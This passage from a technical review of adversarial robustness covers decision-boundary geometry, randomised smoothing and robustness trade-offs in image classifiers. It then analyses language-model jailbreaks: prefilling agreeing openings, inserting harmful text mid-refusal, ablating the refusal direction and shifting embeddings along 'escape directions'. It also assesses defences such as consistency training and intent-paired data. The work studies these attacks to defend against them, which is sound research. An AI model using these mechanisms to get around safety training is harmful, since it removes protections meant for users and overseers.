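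Networks have more room for improvement on real images than on the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the set. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Its errors were about five times as close as they had to be, so high-dimensional geometry cannot be the only reason they were so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the geometry of spheres probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

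### Do real categories have smooth edges?

A sphere has a smooth boundary, but some people doubt that real categories do. They compare such categories to Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess. For many equations with several solutions, the starting guesses that lead to each solution form a fractal, with the regions interleaved at every scale. The success of a business plan might be similar, since a tiny change in the plan can slightly change what people do and eventually lead to a completely different outcome. If many categories are like this, they have no smooth boundary for any training method to find.

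A network that learns a badly warped ellipsoid when the true boundary is a sphere will probably also add its own irregularities when the true boundary is complicated, and these will not match the real ones. This counts against the opposing view that a network can learn a complicated boundary.

The opposing view seems stronger for adversarial examples. A fractal edge between categories could explain why two similar inputs deserve different answers, but an adversarial example has the same right answer as the original input. Two nearly identical photographs of the same bird both show a bird, however intricate the edge between birds and bicycles is. The fractal explanation is more plausible for requests, because changing a single word can change the right answer.

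### The images that a network accepts as a cat

An older idea is that networks assign far too much of the space of possible images to each class. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) describes an attempt to correct this by taking meaningless images that had fooled a network and adding them to its training data. After 15 rounds, new meaningless images still fooled it.

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the excess. For a class such as cats, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples span, mainly with the participation ratio:

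$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. They also estimated $d$ from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. For large sets, this gives only a lower bound.

| CIFAR-10 images, one class at a time | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
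|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The ordinary network's set therefore extends in nearly all of the 3,072 possible directions. Salvatore and colleagues found the same on ImageNet's larger photographs, where an ordinary network's sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. They call this exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples. If the cat set fills almost the whole space, every picture of a dog or a truck must be close to it.

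To support this, they work out the distance in a toy model. The accepted set is a filled ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ dimensions, and both its centre and the starting image are random, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The average squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is then about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of one sixth. The first term adds this up over the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second measures how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid in the other directions.

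The formula agrees with the simulation at low dimensions but not at full dimension. The simulation used radii drawn at random between 6 and 30, which gives $R\approx19.3$. With $D=3072$ and $d=20$, the formula gives a squared distance of 509, and the simulation gave about 500. With $d=3072$, the formula gives 11, but the simulation gave about 50. The formula's value is too low because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, although a random image lies outside the ellipsoid mainly along its short axes. Finding the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, close to the simulated value.

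Either way, the distance falls steeply as the dimension grows, but it remains too large to explain why invisible changes can cross the boundary. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by the usual limit, 8 out of 255, moves it by only 1.7.

### The test on 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 published networks. Under strong attacks, the least robust network classified none of the test pictures correctly, and the most robust classified more than 70%. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and random starting images were farther from those manifolds. The average squared distance rose from almost zero for the manifolds of highest dimension to about 600 for those of lowest dimension.

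Most of the sampled images looked like noise to people, even for fairly robust networks. The exceptions came from the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest dimensions. One network that resisted attacks on 71% of pictures produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

Salvatore and colleagues regard this as evidence that non-robust features are not a complete explanation, because robust networks seem to shrink the whole set instead of just ignoring certain patterns. But the comparison shows only a correlation, because nobody had trained these networks to lower the dimension of the sets, and whatever made them robust could have reduced it as a side effect. A direct test would be to train networks to lower the dimension and check whether they become more robust.

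### How much of the dimension comes from the noise?

A large part of the ordinary network's dimension may come from the starting point of the search. Pure noise has full dimension. With $N$ samples, its participation ratio is about

$$\frac{D}{1+D/N}$$

which is 3,063 for a million samples in 3,072 dimensions. The reported value for the ordinary network is about 3,060. This network accepts images very close to random noise, so the search stops after small changes and the samples are still almost pure noise. The high participation ratio then mostly restates that the distance is short, and the two predictions tested on the 18 networks are not really independent.

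If the starting point matters this much, other starting points should give very different results. Images of a single random colour vary only in their red, green and blue values, so their participation ratio is at most 3. In one informal check, searches from these images gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. Neither 3 nor 3,060 is a reliable estimate of the whole set's dimension.

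Salvatore and colleagues also studied CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. They sampled images that CLIP matched closely to a string of meaningless letters. The set of these images had about the same dimension as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension seems to depend little on what the model has learned about bedrooms.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the set of all images that people would call a cat has full dimension too. Natural photographs of cats are only a small part of that set. It also includes photographs with faint noise added in any direction, since viewers still see a cat in them. A high dimension also does not imply a large volume. Shrinking a 3,072-dimensional set by 10% in every direction leaves its dimension unchanged but divides its volume by about $10^{140}$.

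The evidence about distance is stronger. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs of other classes instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter and varied between networks in much the same way. Networks do accept images that are very close to unrelated ones, but no one has yet shown that the number of dimensions is the cause.

### Refusals decided in the first few words

In language models, the boundary between refusing and answering may depend heavily on how an answer begins. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few words of its answer. A safety-trained model that is forced to begin with words of agreement often goes on to answer a harmful request. A model without safety training tends to continue refusing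 if its answer is made to begin with a refusal. These interventions show that the opening affects the rest of the answer, so a jailbreak may need to change only the odds of a few words.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to how language models learn. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the rest is easy to predict. In ordinary training on sample refusals, the push towards the correct next word is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. A first word with $p=0.01$ therefore gets about 20 times the push of a later word with $p=0.95$, so most of the learning happens at the beginning of the refusal.

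They turn this into a theorem. Suppose that, after some point in the answer, the untrained model gives every next word a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Then, at the start of safety training, the rate at which changes in the parameters affect the probabilities at those later positions is at most

$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw word scores. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the bound is $0.2C$.

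The assumption is stronger than their measurements support. They tested two Llama models without safety training on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound is $C$, which implies no reduction. The push on a later word would still be about half as strong as on a very unlikely first word, so the theory explains why training would affect the opening more than later words, but not why it would affect only the opening.

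Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even when the model had already refused properly and at length. Training a model only to refuse for longer would not address this.

### Repeated openings and the refusal direction

The opening words of refusals also affect how a model represents refusal internally. Removing a single refusal direction can often stop a model from refusing. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) finds that this is partly because refusals are so uniform, very often beginning with the same word.

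When a model learns to begin a refusal with word $r$, the gradient of the loss at the last layer is

$$g=-w_r+Wp$$

where $w_r$ is the list of numbers that represents $r$ in the output layer, and $Wp$ is the average of these lists over all words, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves the internal activity roughly against this gradient, towards $w_r$. If every refusal begins with the same word, every harmful prompt pushes the activity in much the same direction, whatever its subject.

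Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank, which is about 1 when a set of changes all lie along one direction and rises as they spread over more directions. For the list of opening words, the stable rank is one divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. For 80 refusals, it is 2 if half begin with "I" and 16 if 16 different words begin five refusals each.

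The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Over sets of 60 harmful prompts, the changes in activity associated with refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Training on refusals would also move the activity in a direction that partly matched the refusal direction. This match alone shows only that the explanation is consistent with the model.

Labunets then tested the explanation by training separate copies of the model on different versions of a dataset. Each version paired the same 40 harmless chemistry prompts with refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways. Labunets stopped training each copy when it refused at least 60% of the prompts. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher, and removing the refusal direction reduced refusals less. Because only the refusals differed, this is good evidence that repetitive openings help to concentrate refusal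 in few directions.

The result is narrow because it comes from one billion-parameter model and a small set of harmless prompts. Removing a direction requires access to the model's internal activity. Labunets did not test whether varied openings protect against rewording, other text-based jailbreaks, or an attacker who removes several directions at once. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

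### Directions from refusal to an answer

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, ask whether shifting the input embeddings of a harmful request can move the model towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. They call such shifts refusal-escape directions.

In the simplest case, the model's interpretation of the request depends, for small shifts, on a single direction $u$ of length 1. Let $g$ be the gradient of a score for answering with respect to the embeddings. The escape direction is the part of $g$ that is left after removing its component along $u$:

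$$r=g-(g\cdot u)\,u$$

If $g=(3,4)$ and $u=(0,1)$, then $r=(3,0)$. A shift of 0.1 in the first coordinate raises the score for answering by 0.3 and leaves the interpretation unchanged, to a first approximation.

Such escape directions are hardly surprising, because a request has so many dimensions. In a model that represents each word fragment with 4,096 numbers, a request of 20 fragments consists of 81,920 numbers, and only a few directions in that space affect the interpretation. The escape direction disappears only if the gradient lies exactly within those few. Its size, and whether changes to the actual words can move the request along it, matter more than its existence.

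Chen and colleagues also prove that removing these directions completely can conflict with giving useful answers. The proof rests on three conditions:

1. Near a harmful request, there is a well-defined set of directions to which the model's interpretation is sensitive, and small shifts in all other directions leave it unchanged.
2. Harmful and harmless requests lie in one connected region where all the relevant computations are analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly around every point.
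3. To remove the escape directions, the model's main layers must carry out one particular function on the harmful requests. To keep its answers useful, they must carry out a different one on the harmless requests.

If two analytic functions agree on even one small open part of a connected region, they agree on all of it. The layers therefore cannot match the first function exactly on harmful requests and the second exactly on harmless ones.

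Much of the theorem's conclusion comes from its third condition, and most of the rest depends on the word "exactly". No analytic function can be exactly 0 for every $x$ below $-0.1$ and exactly 1 for every $x$ above $0.1$, but $1/(1+e^{-100x})$ is analytic and stays within 0.00005 of the target value on both ranges. Similarly, a model could make its escape directions extremely small and lose little usefulness without contradicting the theorem. The second condition can also fail, because some models send different words through different subnetworks. Their computations are analytic only in separate pieces, and harmful and harmless requests may lie in different pieces.

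Chen and colleagues used 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination of five open models and five kinds of attack. They paired each jailbreak with the original request, which the model had refused, and moved the embeddings in a straight line from the request to the jailbreak. In many cases, the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path. Nearly all of the local shift towards answering was along the escape direction.

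This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of which directions carry the meaning of a request, so they used the gradient of the answering score at the original request as a stand-in. The escape direction at the original request is therefore zero by definition. After they added empty placeholder words to make room for the jailbreak, any part of the gradient that fell on the new positions automatically counted as escape. Because they assigned only one of tens of thousands of directions to meaning, almost any path to a harmful answer would seem to follow the escape direction. They did not test the explanation by suppressing these directions in a model and checking whether jailbreaks then fail.

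## Can the boundary be made smoother, and at what cost?

Researchers can make a decision boundary smoother, and they can prove that changes to an image below a certain small size won't alter the model's decision. Smoothing usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs or requires more computation or a larger model. Smoothing methods developed for images work poorly on text, but two training methods from 2026 make language models more consistent in other ways.

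### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves a trained classifier unchanged and adds a vote. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed one is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

so every number in the input gets independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the example in the plane, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ is wider than the teeth, and the vote turns the zigzag into a nearly round edge.

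Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this method. With two classes, let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. No change to the input with a straight-line distance smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

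1. An attacker who moves the input by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$.
2. Many classifiers would give the winning answer to a share $p$ of the original cloud. The one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it.
3. This flat boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original input. After the move, the winning answer's share is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$.
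4. That share stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. The proof requires no assumptions about the original classifier. We can also derive the radius by treating $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ as a score. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sigma$, and dividing the score by this bound gives the radius.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. They tried several noise levels and report the best one for each radius:

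| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct on unaltered pictures | Guaranteed radius | Correct, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise gives larger radii but lower accuracy. The radii are also small. For comparison, an ImageNet picture consists of about 150,000 numbers, each on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing each number by 4, a common limit in robustness tests, moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 6.1 when the numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

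Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, this usually takes several thousand predictions per input. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for $\sigma=0.5$. An alternative is to build a network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so one prediction is enough for a guarantee.

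Smoothing can also erase real detail. If one class fills a band narrower than $1.35\sigma$, more than half of the noisy copies land outside the band even when the input is in the middle of it, so the vote never goes to that class. The guarantee also covers only the stability of a decision, so it can apply to a wrong one. In the example in the plane, the harmful point halfway between the centre and the left edge is 0.5 from the half that contains all the model's refusals. With $\sigma=0.1$, the model answers nearly every noisy copy, and the method guarantees this wrong decision within a radius of at least 0.5.

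### Why the guarantee weakens for text

Rewording a request is a large change by this measure. Suppose a model represents each word fragment as a vector of 4,096 numbers, with length 1 and at right angles to the vectors for other fragments. Replacing 20 fragments then moves the request by $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. Even if 99.9% of the noisy copies agreed, covering that distance would require $\sigma\approx2$. The noise added to each fragment would have a length of about 130, compared with 1 for the fragment itself, which would make the request unreadable. A translation may have a different number of fragments, and then the distance is undefined.

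The shape of the guarantee depends on the kind of noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that protect against larger changes in some directions than in others, as well as negative results about the method. For text, the noise could be random word substitutions, which would protect against a limited number of changed words. But a guarantee wide enough to cover a full paraphrase would also cover the addition of "not", so it would require obstinate errors, in which the model keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed.

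### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that this may be unavoidable and prove it for an artificial problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Another $d$ features are each only slightly informative:

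$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1),\qquad \eta=3/\sqrt d$$

The average of these weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on them. But an attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can make the weak features of a positive example look like those of a negative one. With $d=3072$, $2\eta$ is only 0.11, and after the attack the average has the right sign 0.1% of the time.

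No classifier can escape this problem, however much data it is trained on. After the attack, a positive example whose first feature is $+1$ looks exactly like an unaltered negative example whose first feature is wrong. If a classifier calls such inputs positive, it is right about the attacked examples and wrong about the unaltered ones. These attacked examples make up 95% of the positives, while the unaltered ones make up 5% of the negatives, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both.

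Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes do not overlap like this. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack can change each value by at most 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of house numbers, the corresponding minimum is 0.094 after three faulty pictures are removed.

If the two classes $X^+$ and $X^-$ are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Its score is

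$$f(x)=\frac{\text{dist}(x,X^-)-\text{dist}(x,X^+)}{2r}$$

For a positive input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so the score is at least 1. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so the score changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of movement. The score therefore meets the conditions given earlier for a margin of at least $r$.

This proof requires knowledge of every possible member of both classes, whereas Yang and colleagues could measure the gap only in samples. The networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 still had much lower ordinary accuracy when they were more robust:

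| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Estimated local rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8 |

TRADES penalises a network for giving different outputs for a picture and its altered copy. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which usually improves its accuracy on new data. On SVHN, combining the two came close to avoiding the trade-off. One version reached 94.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 62.4% under attack, compared with 95.9% and 2.7% for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly, and isn't inherent in the task.

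A robust classifier can also exist and yet be practically impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves this with inputs that have $d-1$ features of $+1$ or $-1$ and a last feature of tiny size $\delta$. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination of the large features, and the sign of the last feature always matches the label. A classifier that uses the last feature is perfect until an attacker sets that feature to zero. A robust classifier has to reproduce the table, but each training example gives only one entry. With 23 features, the table has about 4.2 million entries, so 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of it. Averaged over all tables, any learning method is wrong under attack at least 49% of the time. Real data is less extreme, but networks could also classify CIFAR-10 pictures well from directions in which the pictures hardly vary, and a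 small attack can overwrite such directions.

These results are compatible. For clean photographs, Yang and colleagues make the stronger case that no trade-off is inherent, although learning the robust classifier may take far more data. Harmful and harmless requests are more likely to overlap, since a thief and a locksmith can ask the same question about a car.

### How large a smooth model must be

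A smooth model may need many more parameters than one that merely fits its data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with $p$ parameters trained on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. Part of each answer is random noise with variance $s^2$. If the model's average squared error on the training examples is lower than $s^2$ by $\epsilon$, so that it has partly memorised the noise, then its Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of order

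$$\frac{\epsilon}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model can fit the data with about $n$ parameters, but it needs about $nd$ to fit the data smoothly. With $nd/100$ parameters, its steepest slope must be about ten times as large as with $nd$.

The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that a function with a low Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Evenly spread points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The core of the proof uses random labels of $+1$ and $-1$:

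1. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't take both values often. It takes at least one of them with a probability of only about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. Its chance of matching all $n$ random labels is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

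Bubeck and Sellke compare this with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke estimate an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which implies a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative. Robust ImageNet classifiers are still much smaller. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong ones with 45 to 198 million parameters, and the best classified 62% of pictures correctly under attack.

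The law gives a minimum size, but a larger model may still not be smooth. It also applies only to models that fit the noise, so stopping training earlier could avoid it. The factor $d$ depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a weaker minimum for arbitrary data, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, under which a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. The original law concerns squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends it to classification losses.

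### When adversarial training complicates the boundary

Adversarial training can make a boundary more complicated. In the plane example, training with alterations of up to 0.05 removed the teeth. If the limit were 0.08, the discs around the harmful examples at radius 0.95 would extend out to radius 1.03, and the discs around the harmless examples at radius 1.05 would extend in to 0.97. Neighbouring discs of opposite classes would overlap, and a model trained to fit both as closely as possible could again learn a winding edge.

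In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They picked out the training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack a tenth of the usual strength. Reducing or removing the adversarial changes to these images during training hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduction improved accuracy on unaltered images. Reducing the changes to the other images badly damaged robustness.

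Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength alterations to pictures near the boundary act as noise and complicate the boundary for no benefit. Their experiment gives better evidence for the lack of benefit than for the noise and added complexity, because it measured accuracy and not the boundary's shape. Contradictory labels cannot be the cause, since the classes in CIFAR-10 are too far apart for the allowed alterations to make them overlap. Their training method uses weaker alterations for pictures near the boundary and encourages the network's outputs to change evenly between altered versions of the same picture. They report a better balance of accuracy and robustness than with 14 related methods.

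### A learning method with a proof

In November 2026, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, proved that for one kind of data a method can learn classifiers that are both accurate and robust. The inputs follow a standard bell curve in $d$ dimensions. A classifier has boundary profile $K$ if, for every distance $r$, at most a share $Kr$ of inputs lie within $r$ of its boundary. Let $\text{opt}_K$ be the lowest error of any classifier with this property. For a chosen $r$, the method finds a classifier $h$ with

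$$P\big(x\text{ within }r\text{ of the boundary}\big)\le O(Kr),\qquad \text{error}(h)\le \text{opt}_K+\varepsilon$$

An older method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by its sign, which gives good accuracy but can leave a large share of inputs near the boundary. The obvious repair is to penalise the polynomial for varying within a distance $r$ of each input, but finding its highest and lowest values there is computationally intractable in general. Lange and colleagues avoid this with an extra variable $a$:

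1. Fit a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ so that $Q(x,0)$ is close to the labels, which are 0 or 1.
2. Require that $Q$ rise at least as fast with $a$ as it can change with $x$, or $\|\nabla_x Q\|\le\partial Q/\partial a$. Going from a neighbour $(x+z,0)$ to $(x,r)$ can then never lower $Q$ if $z$ is no longer than $r$, so $Q(x,r)$ is an upper limit for all the values near $x$. In the same way, $Q(x,-r)$ is a lower limit.
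3. Keep the average gap between the two limits to the order of $Kr$.
4. Smooth $Q$ with random noise, because the requirement holds only approximately. Then pick a random threshold between 0 and 1 and classify each input by whether $Q(x,0)$ exceeds it. The decision can change near $x$ only if the threshold falls in the gap there, which is unlikely when the gap is small.

For small enough $r$, the running time is about $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches a known lower limit for a broad class of algorithms that learn without any robustness requirement, so requiring robustness adds little computation. But $\text{opt}_K$ covers only robust classifiers, and a fragile classifier may be more accurate, as in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. The method is also far from practical, since the formula gives about $10^{349}$ steps for $d=3072$,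 $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

### The same response to a request and its disguise

Consistency training applies the idea of stability directly to meaning. It teaches a language model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one, so nobody has to define a distance between the two. In May 2026, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared two versions. In the older one, the model writes refusals to plain requests, and a copy learns to imitate them when it sees the disguised requests. In the new version, the copy learns from its own answers:

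1. Give the copy a disguised request $\tilde x$ and let it write an answer $y$.
2. Give the original model, whose parameters stay fixed, the plain request $x$, and calculate how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer.
3. Adjust the copy to reduce the difference between the two models at each word $y_t$:

$$\log p_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde x,\,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

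where $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before $y_t$. If the copy starts to comply, its words are very unlikely under the original model, which would have refused, so the penalty is large.

Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests, each with a role-play or fictional scenario as its disguise. Against fixed disguises of 100 new requests, both versions reduced the attack success rate from between 32% and 38% to 4% or less. The harder test used an attacker model that reinforcement learning had adapted to each defended model. It practised on 15 requests and then had 40 attempts at each of 83 others. The last two columns show scores on difficult science questions and on mathematics problems:

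| Model | Training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 41% | 89% |
| | Imitation | 17% | 39% | 88% |
| | Own answers | 0% | 43% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57% | 81% |
| | Imitation | 12% | 17% | 57% |
| | Own answers | 1% | 38% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 63% | 91% |
| | Imitation | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| | Own answers | 0% | 58% | 88% |

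Training each model on its own answers gave it strong protection, even against an attacker that had adapted to it. The advantage over imitation is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper Han and colleagues report attack success rates of 12% and 4% after imitation for the two Qwen models. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both ability tests, which doesn't fit the title's claim of minimal degradation. The perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b after imitation means little, because the model was almost unable to answer anything.

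The evidence on over-refusal is thin. Han and colleagues report that imitation made gpt-oss-20b refuse far more harmless requests than the new method did, but they give no over-refusal rate for either method after jailbreak training. They measured over-refusal only in a separate experiment, which taught models to mention relevant safety warnings. In that experiment, the new method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless prompts from 0.89 to 0.81, while the other two models' scores did not fall.

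All the disguises in training were scenarios of one general type, and the adaptive attacker started from similar examples, so the results do not show protection against translation or ciphers. The method also depends on the original model refusing the plain request. Because both prompts in each jailbreak pair called for the same response, the training did not teach the models when a change of context should change the answer.

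### Pairs that differ only in intent

Training on matched pairs teaches a model the opposite, that two similar requests can need different responses. In September 2026, López-Ávila and colleagues used a program to rewrite each harmful political request as two requests on the same subject, one that still asked for manipulation or targeted persuasion and one that asked for something legitimate, such as factual information. Some pairs were clear-cut and others were borderline. The researchers then trained the model to refuse the harmful requests and to keep its answers to the harmless ones close to those it gave before.

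In the main comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts to about 32,000 refusals, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Wrong refusals fell from 33% to 4%, and the model became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Its $d'$, the measure of discrimination in signal detection theory, rose from 1.84 to 2.89. The model refused 88% of the harmful requests, whereas it would have refused only 54% if it had reached the same 4% rate of wrong refusals with $d'$ still at 1.84.

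The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In a separate comparison, a model whose training data included another model's answers to general harmless prompts refused 15.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest. When the data instead included the model's own answers to almost the same prompts, filtered by an automatic check, it refused 5.2% but gave unsafe answers slightly more often.

The evidence comes from one topic and mostly from one model, Qwen3-8B. The same kind of program wrote the training pairs and the test pairs, so the model may have learned some of the program's phrasing habits. López-Ávila and colleagues did not test against an attacker that adapts to the defence, and Han and colleagues did not include harmless counterparts in their jailbreak training. Combining the two methods would address both fickle and obstinate errors, but neither group tried it.

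### Stable boundaries in the wrong place

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust image classifiers divide pictures into categories as people do. They took four adversarially trained classifiers and used an image generator to find pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might choose "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten judgments per picture.

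On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice among the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because people chose between the two models' labels and so always agreed with exactly one model. But none of the four did clearly better than the others. If one had drawn its boundaries as people do, it would have scored far above 50% and the others below.

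Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a better measure of the general mismatch. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusual by design, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs.

Adversarial training keeps a classifier's decision stable near its training images but does not directly constrain where the boundary runs farther away. A classifier can therefore pass the usual robustness tests and still have that boundary where people would not put it. Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often.

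## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Four theorems about language models show that, under certain conditions, every model or defence of a given kind fails in at least one case. People sometimes cite them as proof that jailbreaks are inevitable. These theorems deal with prompts and answers, whereas the earlier ones on sample size, concentric spheres and smooth models dealt with simplified data or with learned functions in general.

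A proof that a failure exists does not show that failures are common or easy to find. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 fragments. If it fails on one in $10^{20}$ of these, it fails on about $10^{74}$ prompts, but someone trying a million random prompts per second would need about three million years to find one. Real attackers search more cleverly than this. GCG, for example, took about 20 minutes per string.

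### A long prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part $P_+$ and an ill-behaved part $P_-$. The idea is that a model learns from many kinds of writer and infers from the text so far which kind it should continue. The probability it gives to a whole text is

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

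where $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. A prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\text{weight of }P_-\text{ after }s}{\text{weight of }P_+\text{ after }s}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

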